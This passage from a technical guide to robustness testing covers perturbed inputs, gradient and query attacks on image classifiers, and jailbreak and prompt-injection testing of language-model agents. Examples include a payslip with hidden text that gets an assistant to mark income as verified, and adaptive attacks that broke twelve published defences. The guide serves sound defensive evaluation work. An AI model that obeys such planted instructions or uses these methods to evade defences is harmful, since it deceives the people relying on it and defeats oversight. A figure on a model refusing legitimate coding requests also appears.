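Paraphrases need a similar check because a rewrite can drop a condition. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 questions, with instructions to keep the objects, the numbers and the order of the options. The researchers discarded a rewrite if either of two judges objected, which left 262. They then read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change in meaning. They did not use the tested models' answers to decide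 which rewrites to keep, because doing so would have biased the result.

A program can reorder the options of a multiple-choice question and update the correct label to match, so this test needs no judge. The test should leave out questions with options such as "both A and B" or "none of the above".

When testers add irrelevant context to a question, they should check that the correct answer stays the same. For a logic puzzle, a program can do this by recomputing the solution with the added rules. Testers should also check whether any drop in accuracy comes from the added content or from the longer prompt. *QMFOL* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, made this second check with the model Qwen3-32B. The model's accuracy was 76.7% on the original puzzles and 75.7% on longer prompts without the distracting rules, so length alone had little effect.

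**Tables.** Altering a past loan application in the lender's records doesn't change the loan's outcome, but it can change how much anyone could infer about that outcome. With 16 of 20 fields blank, even an ideal model would make many mistakes, so a fair comparison would be a second model trained on only the four remaining fields. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a model for tables, blanks 25% or 50% of the test entries and gives every model the same damaged data. It also notes that the model whose score drops least may not have the best score.

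A field may be missing by chance, because of another field (self-employed people have no employer to name) or because of its own value (people with low incomes may leave income blank). *Data Language Models* (2026) treats the third case as the hardest, and blanking fields at random does not test it. In one experiment in *MIRRAMS* (2025), the pattern made little difference. SAINT, a neural network for tables, correctly ranked about 93% of pairs of positive and negative cases when no values were missing and about 87% when 30% were missing, under all three patterns. But the researchers had created those gaps artificially. *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data* (2026) tests random gaps and the real gaps in clinical records separately, and the lender should do the same with its incomplete forms.

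To test stale fields, the lender can replace an applicant's details with those it held six months earlier. It can also add random errors to income, if the errors represent mistakes on the form. If they represent a real pay cut, the recorded outcome no longer applies.

The tester can add noise, gaps, slow drift or a frozen reading to a clean sensor recording and keep the original label, or take the label from a more accurate instrument. For speech, someone should listen to the noisy version to confirm the words are still audible. A delayed signal needs a new label. If an image reaches a car's braking system half a second late, the right decision depends on where the pedestrian is when the image arrives.

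### Results for current models

Romanou's team gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open-weight models six multiple-choice tests with altered prompts. Word-level changes include typing errors and extra spaces. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. Each figure below is the drop in percentage points under the worst change in its group, averaged over the six tests.

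| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models resisted padding much better than the open-weight ones but did little or no better on word-level changes. By default, each word had a 50% chance of containing a typing error, so ordinary users would probably see smaller drops. The low figures for paraphrase may understate its effect, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read.

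Changes can do more harm in combination, and pairs of them lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by up to about 45 points. Even a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, which matters to a buyer choosing between models with similar scores.

The effect of irrelevant text on accuracy varies widely. With 20 irrelevant rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in *QMFOL* fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, and an irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy by 11 to 14 points on average, depending on the type of model.

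*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant context changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by between −2.1 and +0.3 points, but warns that such averages hide changes in individual answers. If 50 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 45 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only half a point although 95 answers have changed. A tester should count these changes, and should also run the unaltered prompts twice to see how many answers change anyway, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Romanou and colleagues used a single run and acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of altering the prompts from this variation between runs.

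Reasoning before answering offers limited protection against degraded inputs. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In the economics exam, models that reason by default scored higher but lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found large differences between reasoning models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved every puzzle even with 128 irrelevant rules, whereas a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that, when given pictures, reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, and often treated those objects as evidence.

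Model size and accuracy on clean inputs are also unreliable guides to robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models recognise what a user wants. Typing errors lowered the score of one seven-billion-parameter model by 1.3 points and that of another by 25.9. *LANTERN* (2026) tested small open models on noisy text and found no clear correlation between size and robustness. The 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each had severe drops in 3.8% of Saxena's settings.

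Stronger models have narrowed the gap for some changes to the input and closed it for a few. On LAION-C, the best image models match or beat the best human observers. But typing errors and distracting text still substantially reduce the performance of some capable models, and these losses are hard to predict without testing each model.

### What a pass shows

If the lender's model passes the missing-fields test, its automatic decisions stay accurate enough, on average, when random fields are blank at the tested severity. Passing gives little evidence about other stresses. It also doesn't show that the model's confidence remains calibrated, which must be measured separately.

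Testing with randomly blanked fields doesn't predict how a model will perform against an attacker, who can choose which fields to leave blank. Suppose a loan application has 20 fields, which gives 190 ways to blank two of them, and that for every applicant who will default, two of these pairs lead to automatic approval. Blanking two fields at random would then get about 1% of those applicants wrongly approved, and the model could easily pass the test. But if the form lets people leave any field blank, an attacker who can request 1,000 quotes can try all 190 pairs and will always find one that gets the loan approved.

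A language model that handles irrelevant text well can still be misled by text written to deceive it. Adding irrelevant rules to the logic puzzles in QMFOL lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by less than one point. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), misleading context overturned 62% to 65% of Gemini's correct answers, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 36% to 40% of GPT-5.4's. Logic puzzles and medical questions are different tasks, so these results give only a rough idea of how much more harm misleading text does. But the misleading passages presented false premises as rules or as statements from an authority, which random irrelevant text would do only by chance.

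## Attacking a classifier by optimisation

An attacker can try all 190 pairs of blank fields on a loan form. An image has thousands of pixels, each of which can change by many different amounts, so nobody can try every combination. The attacker can instead use optimisation to search for the allowed change that raises the model's error the most. For a linear model, a line of algebra is enough to find this change exactly. The standard attacks on neural networks apply that solution repeatedly.

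### The linear case

Take a model that chooses between two classes. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant, and treats the total as the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each input, of at most ε in either direction. The score then moves by

$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i \;\geq\; -\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

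The attacker reaches this limit by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative weight. No other change within the budget lowers the score further.

Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs with a mean absolute weight of 0.05, and ε is 0.03. The attacker can lower the log-odds by 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 1.5. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. The attack lowers this to −0.11, a probability of about 0.47, so the model gives the wrong answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, as in the earlier example with 784 pixels, and typically move the probability by less than one percentage point.

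### From one step to many

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for very small changes it behaves much like a linear model. The gradient supplies the weights. It is a list with one number per pixel, which measures how fast the penalty for a wrong answer, $L$, rises as that pixel gets brighter. Software computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the penalty:

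$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

This single step is the best possible attack on a linear model. On a network it can fail because the gradient may change along the way. If the penalty rises for the first 0.01 of the move and then falls, a step of 0.03 overshoots the peak. Carlini and colleagues note that the method was meant to show that networks are nearly linear, and that many defences withstand it almost perfectly. They advise against using it as the only attack in a test.

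Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest one within the budget. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, the projection clips each value to the allowed range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three steps upward take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. A pixel that starts at 0.99 can't go above 1.00, the brightest value. If the budget instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the projection shrinks the whole change until it fits.

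The tester must choose the step size and the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.001 use at most a third of a budget of 0.03, while very large steps can jump back and forth across the best point. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on common image collections with a budget of 8/255 generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million. The search can also get stuck at a point where every small step makes the attack worse but a better image lies further away. Testers therefore restart it from random points within the budget and keep the best result. At least ten starting points is reasonable.

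The attacker also chooses the penalty, which is usually cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Another option is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. An attack can also aim for one particular wrong class, which sometimes works when pushing the image away from the correct class does not. With a different objective, the same loop can change the model's confidence without changing its answer.

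### Attacks that use only queries

An outsider who uses a model through a web service can't compute gradients. Square Attack needs only the probabilities that the model returns, and works by trial and error:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, with each stripe raising or lowering the pixels by the full ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε, at random for each colour.
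3. Query the model. If the correct class has lost some of its lead over the closest rival, keep the new square, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the answer is wrong or the queries run out.

The attack keeps the change to nearly every pixel at the limit of the budget, as the best attack on a linear model does. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by making gradients useless.

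The lender's system returns only "grant", "refuse" or "refer", without the probabilities that Square Attack uses. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's answer. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original image along the boundary between wrong and right answers. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds changes as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. Black-box attacks in general often take more than 100,000 queries.

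### Counting the worst result for each input

No single attack is the best on every image, so testers run several. Robust accuracy takes the worst result for each image:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model's answer is right after attack $a$ on image $i$, and 0 if it is wrong. An invented example with five images and three attacks shows why the minimum has to come before the average:

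| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | **wrong** | right | right | **wrong** |
| 3 | right | **wrong** | right | **wrong** |
| 4 | right | right | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| 5 | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | **40%** |

The model's accuracy is 80% averaged over the three attacks, and also 80% against the most successful one. But an attacker who can run all three will fool the model on three images out of five. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, accuracy against the strongest attack is often close to the per-image figure.

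Averaging accuracy across attacks is badly misleading when one of the attacks doesn't work. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues ran two versions of an automated PGD attack on a defence called defensive distillation. The versions differed only in the penalty, but one left the model with 99% accuracy and the other with 0%. The average of 49.5% would suggest that the model was moderately robust, when it had no robustness.

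**AutoAttack**, a set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, has become the standard first test for image classifiers. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same if a model multiplies all its scores by ten. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the answer wrong, and the fourth is Square Attack. With AutoAttack, testers no longer have to do most of the tuning they used to get wrong. It also combines attacks with different weaknesses, whereas running PGD alongside a near-copy adds very little.

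*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration on 50 images. The model is a 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, trained to resist attacks. It classifies 46 of the 50 images correctly before any attack. An ordinary PGD attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fools the model on 19 of the 46, leaving 27. The second version of Auto-PGD runs only on those 27 and fools the model on one more, leaving 26, or 52%. On the whole test set, the full set of four attacks puts the network's robust accuracy at 59.53%, so 50 images are enough to compare attacks but give only a rough estimate of robustness.

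### Hidden gradients

Some defences stop gradient attacks by making the gradient useless, but some images within the budget still fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. It has several causes and can happen by accident.

A defence may round each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, so a tiny change to the pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The tester can work around this by using the real rounding to compute the model's answer, but treating the rounded pixel as equal to the original when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

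Very large scores have a similar effect. If the scores for two classes are 200 and 0, the second class has a probability of $e^{-200}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The penalty and its gradient are then exactly zero. This is why one version of Auto-PGD failed completely against defensive distillation, while the other, which used the scores from before softmax, worked.

A third type of defence resizes or shifts the image at random, so the gradient is different each time. The tester can average the gradient over many random draws. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, it has some other problem.

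Such problems often went unnoticed in published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye and two colleagues (2018), examined nine defences. Its attacks broke six completely and one partly, and all seven relied on hidden gradients. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the newer defences they examined, although most of the developers had tried to adapt their own test attacks to the defence. The same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. These studies don't give a failure rate for defences in general. The first two used attacks designed by hand for each defence, and some of the models in the third lost only a little of their claimed robustness.

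Pintor and colleagues wanted to detect such errors automatically. They repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, looked for the reason each attack had failed, and fixed the attack.

| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Robust accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients of zero | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, a network with abrupt jumps in its output | Very noisy gradients | 67% | 9% |
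| Random image transformations | Gradients that change at random | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial images | Tiny gradients and too few steps | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Network with a "reject" option | Search got stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

The team also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. The network showed none of the warning signs and its robust accuracy was 48%, so not every defence failed the team's tests.

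Automated attacks alone would not have found all these failures. The better of the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy only to 51% against JPEG compression, because it had to run on a copy of the network without the compression. It reduced accuracy to 12% against the random transformations and 28% against k-winners-take-all. These results come from only the two Auto-PGD attacks, so the full AutoAttack set might have reduced accuracy further.

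### Checking the attack

A failed attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is faulty. The following checks, mostly from Carlini and colleagues, help tell the two apart.

| What should happen | What it means if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Success rises, or at least never falls, as the budget grows | The attack is faulty, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change |
| With an unlimited budget, success reaches 100% | The search is stuck or the code is wrong |
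| A white-box attack beats a black-box one | The gradients are probably misleading |
| Doubling the number of steps makes little difference | The search had not finished, and the reported robust accuracy is too high |
| Many small steps beat one large step | The step size or the code is wrong |
| Random search finds nothing that the attack missed | The attack has room for improvement |
| The attack succeeds on the same model without the defence | Something other than the defence is blocking the attack |

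The second check works because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image with one from another class. Even with a finite budget, an attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, and no model can then do better than guessing. A paper that claims high robust accuracy at that budget must contain an error.

White-box and black-box attacks should be compared image by image, because totals can hide failures of the gradient attack. Suppose a gradient attack fools the model on 60 of 100 images and Square Attack fools it on 40. If 15 of those 40 are images that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are misleading on those 15, and robust accuracy is at most 25% instead of 40%. The tester should look for what the 15 images have in common and then adapt the gradient attack.

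Pintor and colleagues turned several of these ideas into automatic indicators. To detect noisy gradients, for example, they measure the penalty at 100 points very close to the image and raise a warning if it differs by 10% or more on average. To detect an unfinished search, they check whether the last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement. Another indicator catches a mistake they found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image of the search even if that image no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, this happened for 23% of the images.

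They also ran unlimited attacks on six published robust models, most of them from RobustBench. On every model, the attack got stuck on at least two of the ten images they tried. They concluded that the robustness figures for all six were unreliable, which seems too strong. Ten images is a small sample, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original image hasn't necessarily missed an adversarial example within 8/255. For the Carmon network, one of the six, RobustBench still lists no figure below AutoAttack's 59.53%, although it also accepts results from stronger attacks.

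Passing every check rules out known mistakes, much as a software test does, but the result is still provisional.

### Unreliable attack software

Most testers download an attack instead of writing their own, so the quality of the implementation matters. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers. It allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. It gave each an optimality score for how close it came to the best results of all the attacks combined, across all limits on the size of the change to the image. An attack that always found the smallest known change that fools the classifier would score 100%.

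None of them did, which is another reason to combine attacks. When there was a limit on how much each pixel could change, a version of Auto-PGD was the best attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It scored 97.6%, compared with about 63% for the fast gradient sign method.

Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. Auto-PGD scored 97.5% in its developers' own code and 77.5% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a popular library. When the budget limited the sum of all the pixel changes, the scores were 90.9% and 26%. ART restarted the search five times by default and the original code only once, so the restarts used up the 2,000 passes. Part of the gap comes from the cap on passes, and ART's version might do much better in a longer test. But a tester who used the defaults and the same cap would have greatly overestimated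 the model's robustness.

An attack's original code can score lower than a library's version. On ImageNet, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, the developers' version of Auto-PGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The two used different penalties by default. Another attack, in the Foolbox library, succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images even with an unlimited budget, so it failed the second check in the table. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

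*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary by members of the same team, warns against relying on ready-made attacks without checking them. An easy check is to attack a public model whose robust accuracy is already well established. If a tester's attack leaves the Carmon network with 75% accuracy on the full test set, the attack is weak, and it will be weak on the tester's own model too.

### The best results so far

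RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy for each model, next to its accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet rows below cover only the models that Croce and colleagues offer for download, so they omit a few entries from the full ranking.

| Model | Budget per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
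| ImageNet, most robust | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model still fails on about one in five of the images it normally gets right when an attack changes each pixel by at most 3% of its range. Progress has been steady but has taken a lot of extra data. A well-known 2018 model reaches 44.04% accuracy under attack in the same ranking, and the leader needed 300 million synthetic images on top of a training set of 50,000. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so a better model may exist outside the ranking.

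The most robust ImageNet model has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also a much larger and newer network. The two ResNet-50 rows make a fairer comparison. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 35 points. By the break-even formula used for the lender's defences, this trade improves overall accuracy if more than about 26% of inputs are attacks. Few systems face that many, but adversarial training can still be worthwhile if an error under attack does far more harm than an ordinary one.

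The ranking accepts only defences that AutoAttack can test fairly. Their gradients must generally not be zero, and they can't use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee, as randomised smoothing does. Even with these rules, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but an attack adapted to its unusual layers with BPDA lowered its score to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked it with images made for the network it was built on. A report that gives only an AutoAttack figure for a new kind of defence is therefore incomplete.

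### Patches, physical objects and tables

A robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 applies to small changes spread over the whole image. It provides little evidence about robustness to a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. In the linear example, an attacker who altered all 1,000 inputs by 0.03 could lower the log-odds by 1.5. Suppose instead that a patch covers 100 inputs with weights of average size, and that these inputs start at mid-grey, so each can change by 0.5. The patch can then lower the log-odds by 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5, which reduces the probability from 0.80 to about 0.25. A model could therefore withstand the first attack and still fail against the second. Similarly, the digit classifier that Gilmer and colleagues tested held up within its official limit but failed on every image after they changed the background.

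Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't reliably carry over to weather effects such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, and the three models trained to resist attacks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, so fog may be an especially bad case.

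The attack method carries over to other settings better than the scores do. For a patch, the tester runs PGD but allows changes only inside the patch, and tries several positions. A physical object has to fool the classifier from different distances and angles and in different light, so the tester averages the gradient over many simulated views, as with a randomised defence. The tester then has to print the object and photograph it, because the printer may not reproduce the colours and the simulation may leave out important effects. Pintor and colleagues applied their indicators to malware detectors for Windows and Android and to a system that recognises spoken keywords, which suggests that the checks are useful beyond images.

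Tabular data needs more changes to the method. Some fields, such as whether an applicant rents or owns a home, can't change by a small amount, and a single ε makes no sense for fields measured in euros and in years. The projection has to apply a separate limit to each field and produce a record that could exist. Many credit models are built from decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. To attack these models, the tester needs a query-based search or a smoother substitute model.

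A small table can also make testing easier. In the lender's threat model, an applicant can misstate five fields. If housing status has 4 options and loan purpose has 10, and the tester tries 5 values each for income, time in job and monthly expenses, there are 4 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 versions of each application. A computer can score all of them in seconds. The tester then knows the exact worst case for those values without relying on the strength of an attack, although an income between two of the tested values might still get a bad loan approved.

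## Testing language models and agents against adaptive attackers

Nobody can list every sentence that an attacker might write to a language model, whereas a computer can score all 5,000 versions of a loan application. Optimising an attack is also harder, because words can't be changed by small amounts and a slight rewording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Testers use stored attacks, programs that write and revise attacks, and human attackers. The same model can look almost immune to one of these and weak against another.

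An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. Studies of language models also use the term for attacks in which the attacker doesn't know the defence but revises each attempt after seeing how the system responded.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Suppose the lender gives its customers and staff a language-model assistant. A customer jailbreaks it by talking it into explaining how to forge a payslip. An applicant carries out a prompt injection by uploading a payslip with hidden text that makes the assistant mark the income as verified, and the employee who asked for a summary of the application may never notice.

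Some attacks and defences work for both, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a report from Google DeepMind, call them fundamentally different problems with different threat models. They also need different tests:

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who can write to a page, file or message that the model reads |
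| Test item | A request the model should refuse | An ordinary task, plus an instruction planted in the material |
| The attack succeeds if | The answer contains the forbidden content | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| The defence is too strict if | The model refuses legitimate requests | The agent fails to finish the ordinary task |

A list of forbidden requests doesn't work as an injection test, because the planted instruction may be harmless. Sending a file to a colleague is normal if the user asks for it, but a security failure if the instruction comes from a web page. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor. If the goal were theft, a model might refuse because it recognised theft, yet still follow other instructions planted in the page.

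Jailbreak tests have to count refusals of legitimate requests as well as malicious ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, includes a test that gave its coding agent a fixed set of requests, each run ten times. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests and completed 99.8% of the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests, 92.4%, but completed only 91.6% of the legitimate ones. A test with only malicious requests would have ranked Sonnet 5 above Opus 5. Because the requests were fixed, these figures are a baseline and don't measure resistance to a determined user who adapts after a refusal.

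Some attacks have features of both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a public competition, shows a user persuading a medical assistant to open another patient's records. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the attack succeeds when the assistant takes an unauthorised action, as in an injection. The paper calls it a prompt injection. A test report should therefore state who the attacker is as well as the type of attack.

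### Fixed prompts, automated search and human red teams

A fixed set of prompts is the easiest test to run. Anyone can repeat it, and every model gets the same prompts. But it contains only known attacks, often found against older models, and developers can train on them. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed injections in early agent tests had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025.

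Automated search writes candidate attacks, scores the system's responses, keeps the best candidates and revises them, then repeats. The revisions can come from gradients, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by trial and error) or a language model prompted for improved versions. Gradient methods take a lot of computation and are unreliable on text. One well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 copies of a language model in eight teams, which shared notes and their best results, and limited them to 320 queries per scenario. Search misses attacks that its attacking model can't generate, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce little variety. Search can also exploit errors in the automated judge, so people have to check the successes.

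A human red team is a group of people who try to break the system. People find ideas that programs miss, but they cost more and nobody can repeat their work exactly. They also spread their effort unevenly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people competed for $40,000 and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

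Two comparisons of human and automated attackers seem to contradict each other. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each method the same number of queries to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Their own search program found 47 weaknesses, fixed templates found 18 and human experts found 12. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all the scenarios in the set.

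The two studies controlled for different things. A limit on queries favours a program, because a person thinks longer about each one. A large crowd has an advantage because only one member needs to succeed on each scenario. Wei's team was also evaluating its own method. A sensible order is to run the fixed set of attacks first to catch old weaknesses, then the automated search, and then have people test whatever survives both.

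### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, based on tests that used stored attacks or weak searches for new ones. The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work on each defence, gave it ample computing power and checked every success by hand.

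| Approach | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording around the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% success against PIGuard, above 90% against the rest |
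| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel missed every attack; 95% success against MELON |

MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard agent test, but 96% of attacks when the same test used an adaptive search. Researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they tried.

Attacks on the MELON defence give a rough measure of how much it helps to keep a defence secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction to take it probably came from the material the agent was reading, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew nothing about the design succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who knew it.

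The team warns that its results are not necessarily comparable across defences, because it followed each defence's original test where it could, and those tests differ in their tasks, underlying models and definitions of success. PIGuard's 71% attack success rate therefore doesn't make it the best of the twelve. *AutoDojo* (2026), which uses a search that needs less compute, measured a success rate of only 28% against PIGuard running with a different model, up from zero with fixed attacks.

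Later studies also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the gap is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small open model. Counting only the most successful attack on each defence, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap may be smaller because this study's search for attacks was weaker than Nasr's.

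The defences that have held up best work outside the model. A separate program can decide which actions an agent may take after it reads untrusted text, so fooling the model is not enough for an attack to succeed. AutoDojo found that some defences of this kind still protected against its adaptive attacks. *MetaPI* (2026) found that no defence it tested kept an agent both useful and secure, although its main results come from a single model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing such programs against attackers who know the programs' rules, but leaves open how well they would hold up.

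### How an agent test works

Most injection tests follow the pattern of AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich with 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. A similar test of the lender's assistant would go like this:

1. The tester builds a simulated office with applicants' documents and a loan database, and gives the agent tools to read and change them.
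2. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as summarising an application and saving the summary.
3. The tester plants an instruction in a payslip, where a real applicant could put it. The goal is to change the income's status to "verified".
4. The agent works until it finishes.
5. A program inspects the database. If the status has changed, the attack has succeeded. If the summary is there, the agent has done its job.

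The test needs both checks in the last step because an agent that stops whenever it sees a suspicious document is secure, but anyone who can upload a document can stop its work. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a publicly downloadable version of the test, measures both usefulness and robustness.

A test that checks only the final state can miss harmful actions, such as an agent emailing a file to a stranger and then deleting the sent message. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that tests should examine the whole sequence of actions, and finds that four of the five tests it reviewed rely mainly on simple yes-or-no matching.

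The definition of success can also greatly change the result. In Dziemian's competition, most attacks counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack stayed hidden in only about half of those, so the published success rate was 8.5%.

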